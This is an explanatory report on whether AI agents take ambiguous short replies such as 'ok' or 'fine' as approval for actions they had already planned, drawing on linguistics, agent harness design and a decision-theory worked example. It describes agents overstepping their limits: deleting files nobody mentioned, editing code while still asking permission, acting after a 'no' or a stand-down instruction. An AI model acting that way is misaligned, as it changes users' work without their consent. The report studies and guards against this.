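# Do AI agents read ambiguous short replies in favour of what they already planned?

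## What an ambiguous short reply is, and what would count as bias

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a person by using tools to do things like edit files, run programs, send messages and change records. Agents often propose a step before taking it, and people often answer in a word or two. "Ok", "fine", "sure" and even "no" can leave unclear what the agent may do, so the agent has to work that out from the conversation. Because it has already proposed one of the options, it may favour that option more than the reply warrants.

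In an invented example, a coding agent is repairing payment software and finds a folder of old tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still works. It asks, "Shall I delete the old tests?" The user types "fine".

Most people would probably read "fine" as a go-ahead, in which case the agent deletes the folder. But "fine" can also mean only that the user has seen the message. In that case the user hasn't approved anything yet, so the agent should continue the repair and leave the folder until it hears more. Or the user may be giving up after an afternoon of questions. That is permission of a sort, but from someone who has stopped checking, so the agent would ideally move the tests somewhere recoverable and report that it did so. Or "fine" may mean that the tests are fine as they are, and the agent must keep them.

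An ambiguous short reply is an answer of a word or two that competent readers of the same conversation could interpret in different ways. The ambiguity depends on the context as much as on the word. For example, almost everyone would read "fine" as a yes if it followed "Shall I start with the login page?"

Researchers have defined words like "okay" in different ways. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built test conversations between users and personal assistants, and instructed their classifier to count a bare "okay" or "sure" as accepting the assistant's proposal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with simulated users, gives "Okay", "Alright" and "Understood" as examples of replies that signal only attention. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of reward signals for coding agents, the label for "OK"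 depends on what comes next. It is positive if the user goes on to use the previous result, and neutral if a new task follows or the word stands alone. That rule classifies users' satisfaction rather than their permission, so the three definitions do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a model trained or graded on one of them would learn a different lesson about "okay" than it would from the others.

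Explicit agreement is also uncommon. Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed in a sample of real chatbot conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them. In 41% of cases they moved the proposed activity along without agreeing to it, and in 24% they ignored the proposal. A misreading matters less in a chat than in a session where the assistant can delete things, and people may well answer agents more carefully. But on these figures, an agent that waited for a plain yes would often not get one.

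### How a typed reply reaches the agent

The model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, runs its tools and passes on the user's messages. Anthropic describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent runs. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

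When the user replies, the harness appends the reply to everything that came before and sends it all to the model again. So "fine" arrives as one short item, labelled as the user's, at the end of a long text that contains the agent's proposal and the tool calls that led to it. Nothing in the loop marks the word as a yes or a no. The model might lean toward its plan because the text contains pages of its own work and only one word of reply from the user, but this is a guess about the mechanism, not evidence that it happens.

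Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which they read, explore and write a proposal, and a building mode, in which they make the changes. OpenCode's *Agents*, which documents an open-source harness, describes a Plan agent that does not edit normal project files and a Build agent that may use its tools freely by default. Products differ in how strictly they enforce this separation. When the programmer Ronacher (2025) examined Anthropic's version in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, he found that it was mostly inserted instructions not to make edits, and that the editing tool was still available. Anthropic's current documentation describes a stricter version that blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions altogether.

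Users can give or refuse approval through a software control or a typed reply. At the end of planning, Claude Code shows a menu, and a user who picks "No, keep planning" stays in plan mode. That choice sets the software's state regardless of how the model would interpret the word "no". Harnesses can treat single actions the same way. OpenCode's rules, for example, allow an action, deny it, or make the harness ask first. A typed reply, however, goes to the model as more text, so it permits or blocks an action only if the model reads it that way.

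In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reads what the user has typed, reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, a typed approval lifts a block only if it names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch. Auto mode also blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that predate the session, so if the old tests had no backup, a bare "fine" should not be enough to allow their deletion. Typed prohibitions can be lost, however, because the reviewing model finds them by rereading the conversation, and a "don't push" can disappear when the harness condenses a long session into a summary.

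### Defining plan-directed bias

In this report, the planned action is the step an agent has proposed, or has settled on in its reasoning, before the user replies. An agent shows plan-directed bias if it reads unclear replies in favour of the planned action more often than the words, the context and the stakes justify. A reply that follows a question usually answers it, and people who type "fine" after a proposal very often mean yes, so an agent that takes most such replies as a yes may be right about most of them.

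To show that an agent goes too far, one needs a standard for what the user has permitted, as distinct from what the agent infers they would like. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses the "effective mandate", the scope of action that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized. It lists making unjustified assumptions to resolve an ambiguity, without informing the user, as one way to exceed that mandate.

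*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives a more formal test. An action is licensed if every claim it depends on is settled, resolved or disclosed before the user loses the chance to object. A claim is settled if what the agent has observed shows it to be true. It is resolved if the agent put it to the user as an open question and the user either decided it in favour of the action or explicitly authorized the action as it stands. It is disclosed if the agent told the user about it while the action could still be undone. In the example of the old tests, the claim is that the user wants them deleted. The agent did put this to the user as an open question, but nobody can tell whether "fine" decided it, so the definition identifies the difficulty but doesn't remove it. The agent can still meet the definition by finding something that settles the claim, by asking again, or, if the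 project has a full backup, by deleting the folder and saying so at once.

No test of this kind can directly observe what the user meant. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, distinguish whether an action follows the rules, which has a yes-or-no answer, from whether the user wanted it, which can only be estimated. They argue that even feedback given afterwards measures what people will tolerate rather than what they meant. In practice the standard has to be the judgment of independent readers, who agree fairly well but not perfectly. In Chen and colleagues' study, human judges chose the action that the researchers had marked as correct 88% of the time, in conversations much clearer than the one about the tests. A single disputed deletion therefore cannot establish bias, though a lopsided tally over many replies could.

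### What looks like bias and is something else

If the user wrote ten minutes earlier that the old tests were dead weight, "fine" means delete them, and an agent that does so has used the context correctly. This should not count as bias just because the agent had already planned the deletion. But the result alone doesn't show how the agent arrived at its reading. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents ought to hold back, describes five cases built on verbs with more than one meaning, and no model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. It calls a harmless outcome of this sort "safety-by-luck", because the model happened to choose the less risky meaning without noticing the ambiguity.

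General eagerness is a tendency to act rather than wait or ask, whatever the agent had planned. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies its effects, "goal-reasonable actions the user never sanctioned", as when an agent told to tidy up destroys a file that nobody mentioned. An agent can be eager when there is no reply to misread, or even no meaningful task description. In *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user describes an agent that asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited the code in the same turn, while the user was still reading the question. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found that models could keep issuing actions even after their task description was replaced with "xxxx".

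Eagerness to act can even lead an agent to abandon its earlier choices. In the group games of *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), language models changed their answers far more than human players did, in situations where keeping the same answers might have served the group better. Attachment to a plan does not explain these changes. Product settings can add to this eagerness. For example, auto mode in Claude Code nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask what the user meant.

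Failing to follow a clear instruction is a separate problem. If the user types "no, keep them" and the agent deletes the tests, the agent had no ambiguity to resolve. Real cases are often harder to classify, including the much-discussed session that began with "Shall I implement it?" and a "no". *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that took "continué" as approval to install software it had recommended six hours earlier. The word was ambiguous, but an instruction to stand down was still in force, so the episode is not a pure example of misreading.

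An agent makes the opposite error, yielding, when it drops a sound plan because it read a neutral reply as criticism. Suppose the old tests really are useless and the user replies "ok" to the agent's suggestion to delete them, but the agent apologises and keeps them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier findings that models give in to confident challengers. Those findings make yielding plausible, but only by analogy, because a user who types "ok" isn't challenging anything. The same agent might well make both errors, pushing ahead after a flat "ok" and backing down after a "hm".

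### Why the proposal has to be turned round

In most sessions the agent plans to do something, so counting how often it acts after an unclear reply cannot separate attachment to its plan from a general tendency to act. Reversing the proposal separates the two. Suppose an agent is looking at a setting in a configuration file. In one conversation it asks, "Shall I change it?" In another, otherwise identical, it asks, "Shall I leave it?" Both times the user gives a reply that half of careful readers would take as agreement and half as disagreement. An agent with only one strong tendency would then behave as follows.

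| Tendency | After "Shall I change it?" | After "Shall I leave it?" |
|---|---|---|
| General eagerness to act | Changes it | Changes it |
| Plan-directed bias | Changes it | Leaves it |
| Yielding | Leaves it | Changes it |
| General reluctance to act | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The eager agent and the plan-biased agent behave the same way when they have proposed changing the setting. When they have proposed leaving it alone, the eager agent changes it anyway, while the plan-biased agent sticks to its proposal. Yielding also differs from caution, because a yielding agent that has proposed doing nothing will act.

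Real agents will be mixtures of these. The table also leaves out asking for clarification, which is often the sensible response when a reply supports both readings equally. The two conversations differ in stakes as well, because wrongly leaving a setting alone is usually easier to fix than wrongly changing it. An agent might therefore reasonably want more evidence before making a change, and any number computed from such pairs would have to allow for that.

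### The missing measurement

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to measure plan-directed bias directly. Such a study would have to give agents unclear replies, vary only what the agents had planned, and compare the agents' readings with those of independent people.

Chen and colleagues ran the closest study. Their 160 scenarios involve a standing arrangement, such as the assistant accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version of the history, the assistant proposes the arrangement and the user agrees. In another, the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. In a third, the assistant never proposes anything. Several months later in the simulated history, an invitation arrives. With the whole conversation available to them, the four models tested carried out the ignored arrangement more often than the one nobody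 had proposed, by 23 to 44 percentage points. Comparing against the no-proposal version removes much of the effect of the models' general eagerness to act, so this is evidence that an earlier proposal can make an agent more likely to take an action without the user's consent. The effect was less consistent in two complete assistant programs with their own memory, ranging from a decrease of 3 points to an increase of 24.

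This study doesn't answer the question about "fine", for two reasons. The researchers did not vary who had made the proposal, so the effect may come from having the arrangement in view, whoever wrote it. They also deliberately excluded unclear replies. Their instructions for writing the replies that ignore a proposal forbid "ok", "okay", "sure" and "fine".

A smaller follow-up with 40 scenarios and one model did use replies that continued the activity without agreeing to the arrangement, such as "Email me the schedule and the address." The model later acted on the arrangement 31% of the time, the same rate as when the user had changed the subject, compared with 43% after explicit acceptance. The researchers did not mark those actions as simply right or wrong, because a user who asks for the schedule may be accepting only the immediate step, so the 31% rate cannot show whether the model read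 too much into the reply.

Work on planning has the opposite gap. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that models reinforce their own prior choices whether or not they were correct, a tendency that plan-directed bias would require. Its tests cover web research and mathematics problems, where the model misjudges a search result or a line of working, and it leaves coding and planning agents to future work.

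## What people mean by "no", "ok" and "fine"

Judging whether an agent reads short replies too much in favour of its plan requires knowing what people usually mean by them. Linguists have studied "yes" and "no" in detail, and conversation analysts, who work from close transcripts of recorded talk, have done the same for "ok" and "mm-hm". Nearly all of this work is on conversation between people, so it applies to agents mostly by analogy, but it shows that much of the ambiguity comes from how the question was asked.

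"Yes" and "no" mean little on their own. The linguist Krifka treats them as referring back to a proposition from earlier in the conversation, much as "she" refers back to a person. "Is Jane coming?" introduces the proposition that Jane is coming, which "yes" affirms and "no" denies. "Shall I delete the old tests?" works the same way.

### Negative questions

"Is Jane not coming?" is harder to answer. If she is coming, English speakers can say "Yes, she is" or "No, she is". If she isn't, they can say "No, she isn't" or, a little less naturally, "Yes, she isn't". Goodhue and Wagner, in *Intonation, yes and no*, call the two words interchangeable in answers to questions like this.

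Languages differ in how they answer negative questions. Holmberg, in *How to answer negative questions*, describes two systems. Suppose an agent asks, "Do you not want me to run it?" and the user doesn't want it run. In a polarity-based system the user answers "no", because the answer is negative ("No, I don't"). In a truth-based system, also called agree/disagree, the user answers "yes", because the negative statement is true ("Yes, that's right, I don't"). Linguists usually put English in the polarity-based group and Japanese in the truth-based one. French has an extra word, "si", for contradicting a negative statement. If someone remarks that Claude isn't at home, "si" means that she is and "non" means that she isn't.

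Linguists disagree about why English allows both answers. On Krifka's account, as Goodhue and Wagner describe it, a negative question supplies two propositions, that Jane is coming and that she is not, and "yes" or "no" can refer to either. Roelofsen and Farkas (2014), in *Polarity particle responses as a window onto the interpretation of questions*, argue instead that each word has two uses. "Yes" can mark an answer as positive or as agreeing with what came before, and "no" can mark it as negative or as disagreeing. Holmberg attributes the ambiguity to the grammar of the question, where "not" can occupy two positions. His theory predicts that a given speaker will find "Yes, she isn't" either perfectly natural or quite wrong, but most of the people Goodhue and Wagner asked rated it somewhere in between. All three theories allow "yes" to carry opposite meanings, so the dispute matters little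 for an agent.

Goodhue and Wagner also tested how listeners interpret "yes" and "no" on their own. In one of their dialogues, Mark is late for a presentation and notices that his colleague Taylor is still on the phone. He asks, "Are you not coming to the presentation?" Participants heard a one-word answer and chose whether Taylor was coming (the positive reading) or not. Across eight such dialogues, they gave "no" the positive reading in 30% of trials and "yes" the positive reading in 53%, which is close to an even split.

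Intonation helped listeners much more. English has a tune for contradicting people that, on a single word, starts high, drops and then rises. Listeners chose the positive reading for 65% of answers with this tune, compared with 26% of answers with an ordinary falling tune. Catalan speakers rely on both intonation and gesture to interpret "sí", according to *Prosody and gesture in the interpretation of yes-answers to negative yes/no-questions* (2015), but a typed reply has neither.

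After some negative questions, however, "no" has a clear meaning. Goodhue and Wagner note that when "not" moves to the front of the sentence, as in "Isn't Jane coming?", speakers of American English answer as if the question were positive. "Don't you want me to run it?" has the same form, so an American who types "no" is telling the agent not to run it. The same reply to "Do you not want me to run it?" is ambiguous. A user whose first language is truth-based might still follow that system when answering in English, and the agent couldn't tell from a one-word reply.

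### How models use "yes" in six languages

Language models are also inconsistent when they answer negative questions themselves. For *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The models read up to 105 short stories and judged what a character had done. The researchers varied the question's wording and the kind of answer they asked for. In one condition, the model had to begin its sentence with "yes" or "no", which let them compare the opening word with the sentence that followed.

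They first applied a fixed rule, under which "yes" always affirms the term in the question. The rule contradicted the model's own sentence in an average of 3.3% of replies to plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. When other model judges reviewed a sample of these conflicts, they agreed with the sentence more than 90% of the time for negative questions but only about half the time for plain ones, so the true rate of conflict after plain questions is probably lower than 3.3%.

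The wording of a negative question mattered, as did the language. The table shows how often the eight models, on average, followed the polarity-based system. A score of 1 means the models always paired "yes" with a sentence such as "I agree", and 0 means they always paired it with one such as "I do not agree".

| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not agree?" |
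|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| French | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 0.80 | no equivalent tested | 0.42 |
| Korean | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The column headings are English examples of each type, and the researchers wrote separate questions for each language. The English scores fit the distinction between "Don't you" and "Do you not", but the questions also used different verbs, so word order may not explain the whole gap. Individual models ranged from 0.01 to 0.50 on the English "Do you not" questions. Even models from the same company differed. When asked "Do you not oppose?" in Japanese, Claude Opus 5 mostly followed the polarity-based system and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly followed the truth-based one.

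This is only indirect evidence about agents, because the models were writing "yes" rather than interpreting a user's "yes", and a model might do the two differently. Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence instead of scoring the first word, but an agent can't do that when the user has typed only one word.

### "Do you mind if" and either-or questions

"Do you mind if I run it?" reverses the usual answers even though it contains no "not", because a user gives permission by not minding. Taken literally, "no" lets the agent go ahead and "yes" stops it. But people also respond to the request behind the question, with "sure" or "yeah, go ahead". Wiltschko's *Response particles beyond answering* shows that "yes" and "no" can express agreement or disagreement with things other than yes-no questions, including commands. A bare "yes" might therefore mean "yes, I mind" or "yes, do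 it". "No" is more reliable here and gives permission, so an agent that treated every "no" as a refusal would misread it.

Either-or questions cause a different problem. In speech, the answer that fits depends on the pitch of the last option. Roelofsen and Farkas imagine someone who wants to write to a Russian called Igor and asks, "Does he speak English, or French?" If the pitch falls on "French", the person asking assumes that Igor speaks one of them and wants to know which, so neither "yes" nor "no" answers the question. If the pitch rises on both languages, "no" works because it rules out both, but "yes" still doesn't because it leaves open which one he speaks.

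In writing, an "or" question that asks someone to choose looks the same as one that asks for a yes or no. If an agent asks, "Shall I delete the tests or archive them?", a typed "no" probably rejects both options, while a typed "yes" leaves the choice open. An agent that was leaning toward deletion and took "yes" as support for it would be showing a very simple form of plan-directed bias. Questions that end in "or not" are an exception, because "Shall I delete them or not?" takes a plain "yes" or "no", much like "Shall I delete them?"

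### What "ok" does in conversation

Conversation analysts distinguish several uses of "ok". It can accept a proposal, as when one person says "Let's start with the login page" and the other says "ok". It can be a continuer, a brief signal that the listener is following and doesn't want to take over, which is how people usually use "mm-hm". It can also close a topic, as when someone says "ok" and gets up to leave. "Right" has these uses too, and can also confirm that a statement is true. Listeners tell the uses apart largely by intonation and by what came just before.

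Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, recorded people in France talking to ChatGPT's voice mode, and their transcripts include "d'accord" ("ok") used in different ways. When a player in a card game mentions that a friend would rather use three cards, ChatGPT says "d'accord" to accept the change. A woman the researchers call Emma, who has impaired vision, also says it while using ChatGPT to read a newspaper, after hearing that the text goes on to wishes for 2023. ChatGPT hasn't proposed anything for her to accept, so she is probably just letting it continue. Later, when it agrees to read the whole text, she closes the matter with "voilà" ("there you go").

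ChatGPT handled these replies badly. In Emma's first conversation with a voice agent, she said something like "ok" or "yes" five times in a short stretch, and each time ChatGPT started its next sentence and then broke off. In three cases it responded as if she had made a point, with "exactly!", "yes!" or "perfect", before it carried on. The only such reply that did not interrupt ChatGPT was a whispered "oui". After the fifth interruption, Emma twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, and she made no more such replies in the remaining minutes.

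Rudaz and colleagues attribute the interruptions to how the software detects turns. It appears to treat any speech followed by silence as a complete turn, whatever the words mean. One of the five times, ChatGPT resumed reading, which suggests that the model can treat "ok" as a signal to keep going even when the software has cut it off. So the recording, of a single user, isn't evidence that models misunderstand such signals.

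Typed conversations have a similar limitation, though, because the model has to respond to every message. A user who types "ok" only to show that they have read a message still triggers a response. If the agent has already planned an action, carrying it out may be the most obvious way to continue, although a short acknowledgement would work just as well.

Typing also makes it harder to tell what an "ok" refers to. A listener can say it right after the sentence it concerns, but a typed "ok" usually comes after the agent's whole message. If the agent reports a finished repair, warns about a slow database and then proposes to delete the old tests, the "ok" may refer to any of these. A long gap makes this worse, as in the "continué" case.

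### Why people soften refusals

Conversation analysts have also found that people usually agree quickly and in few words, but tend to disagree after a pause or a "well", giving a reason and often without saying "no". Following the sociologist Harvey Sacks, they call this the preference for agreement. The term describes how people give their answers, and someone can follow the pattern while privately wanting to refuse.

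*Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (Wang, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from ordinary exchanges. A Chinese speaker who asks whether there is a water bottle in the car is told "Let's just use a can." A Korean speaker with a cold asks for headache medicine and is offered cold medicine instead. Both answers mean no. A user who responds to "Shall I delete the old tests?" with "let's just move them somewhere" is refusing in the same way.

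"No" is stronger evidence of what someone wants than "ok" or "fine". A reluctant user may type "ok" because agreeing is easier than explaining an objection. In speech, a pause might reveal that reluctance, but a typed reply doesn't show how long the user hesitated unless the harness records it. It is much harder to see why a user who wanted the tests deleted would type "no". People may well be blunter with software than with each other, which would make a typed "ok" more trustworthy than a spoken one. Even so, an agent that leans toward its plan is more likely to go wrong by treating a weak "ok" as approval than by treating a "no" as refusal.

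### Collections of yes-no answers

People often answer yes-no questions without saying "yes" or "no". *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in Dialogues from Multiple Domains* (Wang, Rashid and Blanco, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of 18 hours of speech in which 27% of questions received such an answer. Researchers have built several collections of these indirect answers to train and test language models. The largest of the well-known English ones, Circa, has about 34,000 questions with answers written by paid workers. Another has about 2,500 from telephone calls, and a third has about 5,900 adapted from the television series *Friends*.

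Mathur, Park and colleagues (2023) collected 4,442 question-and-answer pairs from Twitter for *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in User-Generated Content*. Their annotators judged 41% of the answers to mean yes, 30% to mean no and 12% to mean probably yes or probably no. The remaining 17% leaned neither way. Keywords were a poor guide to meaning, since 13% of the answers that meant yes contained a positive word such as "sure" and 12% contained a negative one such as "never". When someone asked whether it was ok to read in a bar, the annotators marked the reply "Sure, if you don't mind getting beaten up" as no.

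This doesn't show that "sure" and "no" are unreliable replies to an agent. Mathur and colleagues left out every answer of fewer than six tokens (words or pieces of words), so their collection contains no one-word replies. People also often joke on Twitter, and they are less likely to do so when approving changes to their own files.

The annotations also show how competent readers disagree. Two people labelled each answer, and they seldom chose opposite meanings. Most of their disagreements were between "yes" and "probably yes", between "no" and "probably no", or between "unknown" and some other label. Readers of an ambiguous "fine" may well divide in a similar way, with some taking it as approval and others thinking it leaves the question open, rather than splitting between approval and refusal.

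How often an indirect answer means yes also depends heavily on the setting. Wang, Rashid and Blanco labelled 300 such answers from each of three sources. In flight-booking conversations written by paid workers, 90% meant yes and 3% meant no. The travel agent in these conversations often asks the customer to confirm an arrangement. In film scripts, only 27% meant yes, and more than half leaned neither way. An AI agent that asks a user to confirm routine steps is in a similar position to the travel agent, so it has some reason to expect a yes. It has less reason when it proposes something unusual, such as deleting a folder that nobody had mentioned.

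### Replies to a plain "Shall I do X?"

There is strong evidence that a bare "no" is clear when the agent ends its message with one plain, positive question, such as "Shall I delete the old tests?" English speakers freely swap "yes" and "no" after negative questions, but in Goodhue and Wagner's experiments, people found "No, I am" unnatural as an answer to a positive question.

Roelofsen and Farkas review an experiment by Kramer and Rawlins that comes closer to an agent's situation, because the participants read the dialogues and many of the answers were a single word. In one item, Sue asks, "Did John send the email?" and Bill answers, "No." After positive questions like this one, participants judged "no" true if the event hadn't happened and false if it had. Their judgments were much less consistent after negative questions.

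Wang, Hossain and colleagues provide some support from everyday language. They wrote simple rules that classify an answer by words such as "yes" and "no", and checked the rules' accuracy on samples of 200 answers in each of five languages. The rules were right 93% to 97% of the time in Korean, Chinese, Turkish and Spanish, but only 65% of the time in Hindi, for which the researchers had used tweets.

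One small exception is that "no" may respond to a doubt the questioner has let show. Goodhue and Wagner suspect this because they noticed that, after a positive question, people disliked "No, I am" less than "Yes, I'm not". If an agent writes, "You may not want this, but shall I delete the old tests?", a user could answer "no, go ahead" to dismiss the doubt. Without "go ahead", the natural reading is still a refusal.

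A bare "no" can leave unclear how much the user is refusing. If the agent has written, "The old tests are obsolete. Shall I delete them?", the user may be denying that the tests are obsolete or just refusing the deletion. They may want the agent to wait, archive the tests or drop the subject. The agent might need to ask which, but on any of these readings it must not delete the tests now. So in the session that began with "Shall I implement it?" and a "no", the user had clearly told the agent not to go ahead.

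The same reasoning applies when the agent proposes to do nothing. A user who answers "no" to "Shall I leave the setting alone?" clearly rejects leaving it alone, so they presumably want some change. But unless the conversation has already identified one, the agent can't tell from the reply what to change.

"Yes", "sure" and "go ahead" clearly approve the step in question, barring sarcasm. "Ok" is nearly as clear when it directly follows a single question, because the agent has stopped to wait for an answer and the user is unlikely to mean only "keep talking". It is ambiguous when the agent has announced a step instead of asking about it. After "I'll delete the old tests next", "ok" may mean that the user agrees or only that they have read the message.

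"Fine" is less clear, even after a plain question. It usually means the user accepts the proposal, but without a tone of voice it could mean something else. "Right", "hm" and "I see" don't clearly answer the question, so an agent has little reason to treat them as a yes. A fixed set of words for approval would avoid some of these doubts, if users remembered to use them.

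## When acting on an unclear reply is justified

Suppose the agent repairing the payment software writes, "I'll delete the old tests next", and the user types an "ok" that could be approval or just acknowledgement. An unbiased agent would estimate how likely approval is, then weigh how much each possible mistake would harm the user. It can make the estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers below are invented.

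### Estimating the chance of approval

Let p be the chance, before the reply, that the user wants the deletion. Here p is 0.8, perhaps because the agent's earlier suggestions were sensible and the user went along with most of them. For simplicity, the example treats anyone who wants the deletion as approving it, and everyone else as only acknowledging the message. Let a be the share of approving users who type "ok" (0.3), and b the share of merely acknowledging users who type it (0.6). The chance of approval after the reply, q, is then

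q = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12) = 2/3

Out of 100 such users, 80 approve, and 24 of those type "ok". The other 20 only acknowledge, and 12 of those type "ok". So 24 of the 36 "ok" replies are approvals.

The "ok" lowers the chance of approval from 80% to 67%, even though it is a positive word, because in this example most people who approve type something stronger, such as "yes" or "go ahead". After a direct question, such as "Shall I delete the old tests?", people who approve would probably be more likely to reply "ok" than people who don't, so the reply would raise the chance of approval.

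### Weighing the costs

The agent can delete the tests, wait, or ask. Let q be the probability that the user wanted the action, U the loss from an unwanted action, W the loss from waiting when the user wanted the action, and K the loss from asking a question. The average loss is (1 − q) × U for acting, q × W for waiting, and K for asking. Suppose W is 1, K is 0.2, and U is 9 if the deletion is permanent or 0.3 if the user can easily undo it.

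| Option | Permanent deletion | Easily undone deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 1/3 × 9 = 3.00 | 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.10 |
| Wait | 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 | 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 |
| Ask | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the deletion is permanent, the agent should ask. If the user can easily undo it, the agent should go ahead, although it will be wrong a third of the time.

Acting is better than asking only when q is greater than 1 − K/U. For the permanent deletion, that threshold is about 98%, so the agent should ask even if approval is very likely. For the easily undone deletion, it is 33%. Bhatia and Neuman argue that reversibility should be the main factor in how confident an agent must be, and it makes a large difference in this example.

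The table assumes that a question always settles the matter, but users sometimes answer with another "ok". If a quarter of questions got an unclear answer and the agent then waited, the expected loss from asking would be 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.67, or about 0.37, which is still less than that from waiting from the start. Users who say "yes" without reading are a worse problem, and Bhatia and Neuman warn that systems that ask too often train people to do this. If more than about 16% of the users who hadn't approved the permanent deletion said "yes" out of habit, asking would have a higher expected loss than waiting.

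### Why an unbiased agent often sides with its plan

Even after the discouraging "ok", approval is still twice as likely as not. Agents mostly propose things users want, so an agent that had to guess would be right to guess that the user approves of its plan.

It would also be right to guess that way every time. When the probabilities and consequences are the same in each case, so is the best option. If the deletion is easy to undo, an unbiased agent would delete after all 36 "ok"s, not just two thirds of them, and be wrong 12 times. If the deletion is permanent, it would ask after all 36. A record of an agent that always sided with its plan and was often wrong is therefore not enough to show bias. One would also need to know how serious its mistakes were.

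### Where bias can enter

An agent can start with too high a value of p. Its reasons for planning the deletion, such as the user's remark that the tests were dead weight, may justify a higher estimate of the chance that the user wants the tests deleted. But the plan itself is no further evidence, so an agent that counts both the remark and its plan counts the remark twice. Experience can also inflate p, because some users who never complained about earlier deletions didn't notice them.

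The agent can also misread "ok". If it swapped a and b, believing that 60% of approving users and 30% of the others type "ok", it would put the chance of approval at 89% instead of 67%.

Finally, the agent can set U too low, for example by assuming that a backup exists. This is plan-directed bias only if the error favours whatever the agent proposed, so that it underestimates the harm of deleting when it proposed deleting and the harm of keeping when it proposed keeping.

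In the example, a single error would have to be large to make the agent delete the tests permanently. The agent would need to start with p at about 99%, believe that "ok" is 11 times as common among users who approve as among those who don't, or put U below 0.6. But smaller errors in the same direction can combine, even if none would look very serious alone. With p at 0.9, a and b swapped, and U at 3, the agent would estimate the loss from deleting at 0.16, which is less than the loss from asking.

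### Looking, asking or disclosing

The calculation depends on numbers that an agent can only estimate, and a biased agent will estimate them badly. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* gives a test for licensed actions, the Look-or-Ask Standard, that avoids most of these estimates. For every claim behind an action, the agent must have seen that it holds, have the user's answer, or disclose the claim while the action can still be undone, however unlikely a mistake is.

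The standard draws on presupposition theory, the linguistic study of what speakers take for granted. Someone who says "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that only one reservation fits the name. People normally accept such assumptions unless somebody objects, and the paper treats a search result as a possible objection. If the search returns two matching reservations, the agent can no longer assume there is only one.

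With the old tests, the agent announced the deletion without asking whether the user approved, so "ok" cannot have answered that question. The agent still has to look, ask or, if the deletion is reversible, disclose.

The paper also proves a limit on what any agent can do without asking. If two situations look the same to the agent even after every lookup it is allowed to make, it must be equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question. An "ok" that means "yes" and an "ok" that means "I've read this" can look the same in this way. Telling the agent to be more careful would then make it act less often on both, by the same amount, without helping it tell them apart.

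An agent can settle some uncertainties by checking for itself and others only by asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks. In 89.1% of them, the information at issue was about the state of the world, which an agent can check with its tools, while in the other 10.9% it was about what the user wanted. For example, an agent can look up whether any program still uses the old tests, but if the conversation doesn't show what the user meant by "ok", only the user can say.

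Li and colleagues have a model produce several interpretations of the user's goal and predict the next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If they agree but the right action is still unclear, it checks its environment, and otherwise it acts. The agent therefore doesn't ask which of two readings of "ok" is correct when both lead to the same next step. However, a model that leans toward its plan may produce only interpretations that favour that plan, in which case the agent would not ask the user.

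The Look-or-Ask Standard and the expected-loss calculation agree about the old tests. They differ when a mistake is very unlikely but permanent. If q were 99.9%, the expected loss would be 0.009 for deleting and 0.2 for asking, so the calculation would favour deleting, while the standard would still require the agent to check or ask. Checking or asking before every small step would waste a lot of people's time. For permanent actions it seems worthwhile, because an overconfident agent cannot use its own estimate to justify skipping the check.

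### The rule for human agents

Lawyers have long dealt with unclear instructions to agents who act for others, such as brokers and banks. Their rules don't bind language models, but the problem is similar. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* quotes the second *Restatement of Agency*, an American legal reference work from 1958. According to the *Restatement*, an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

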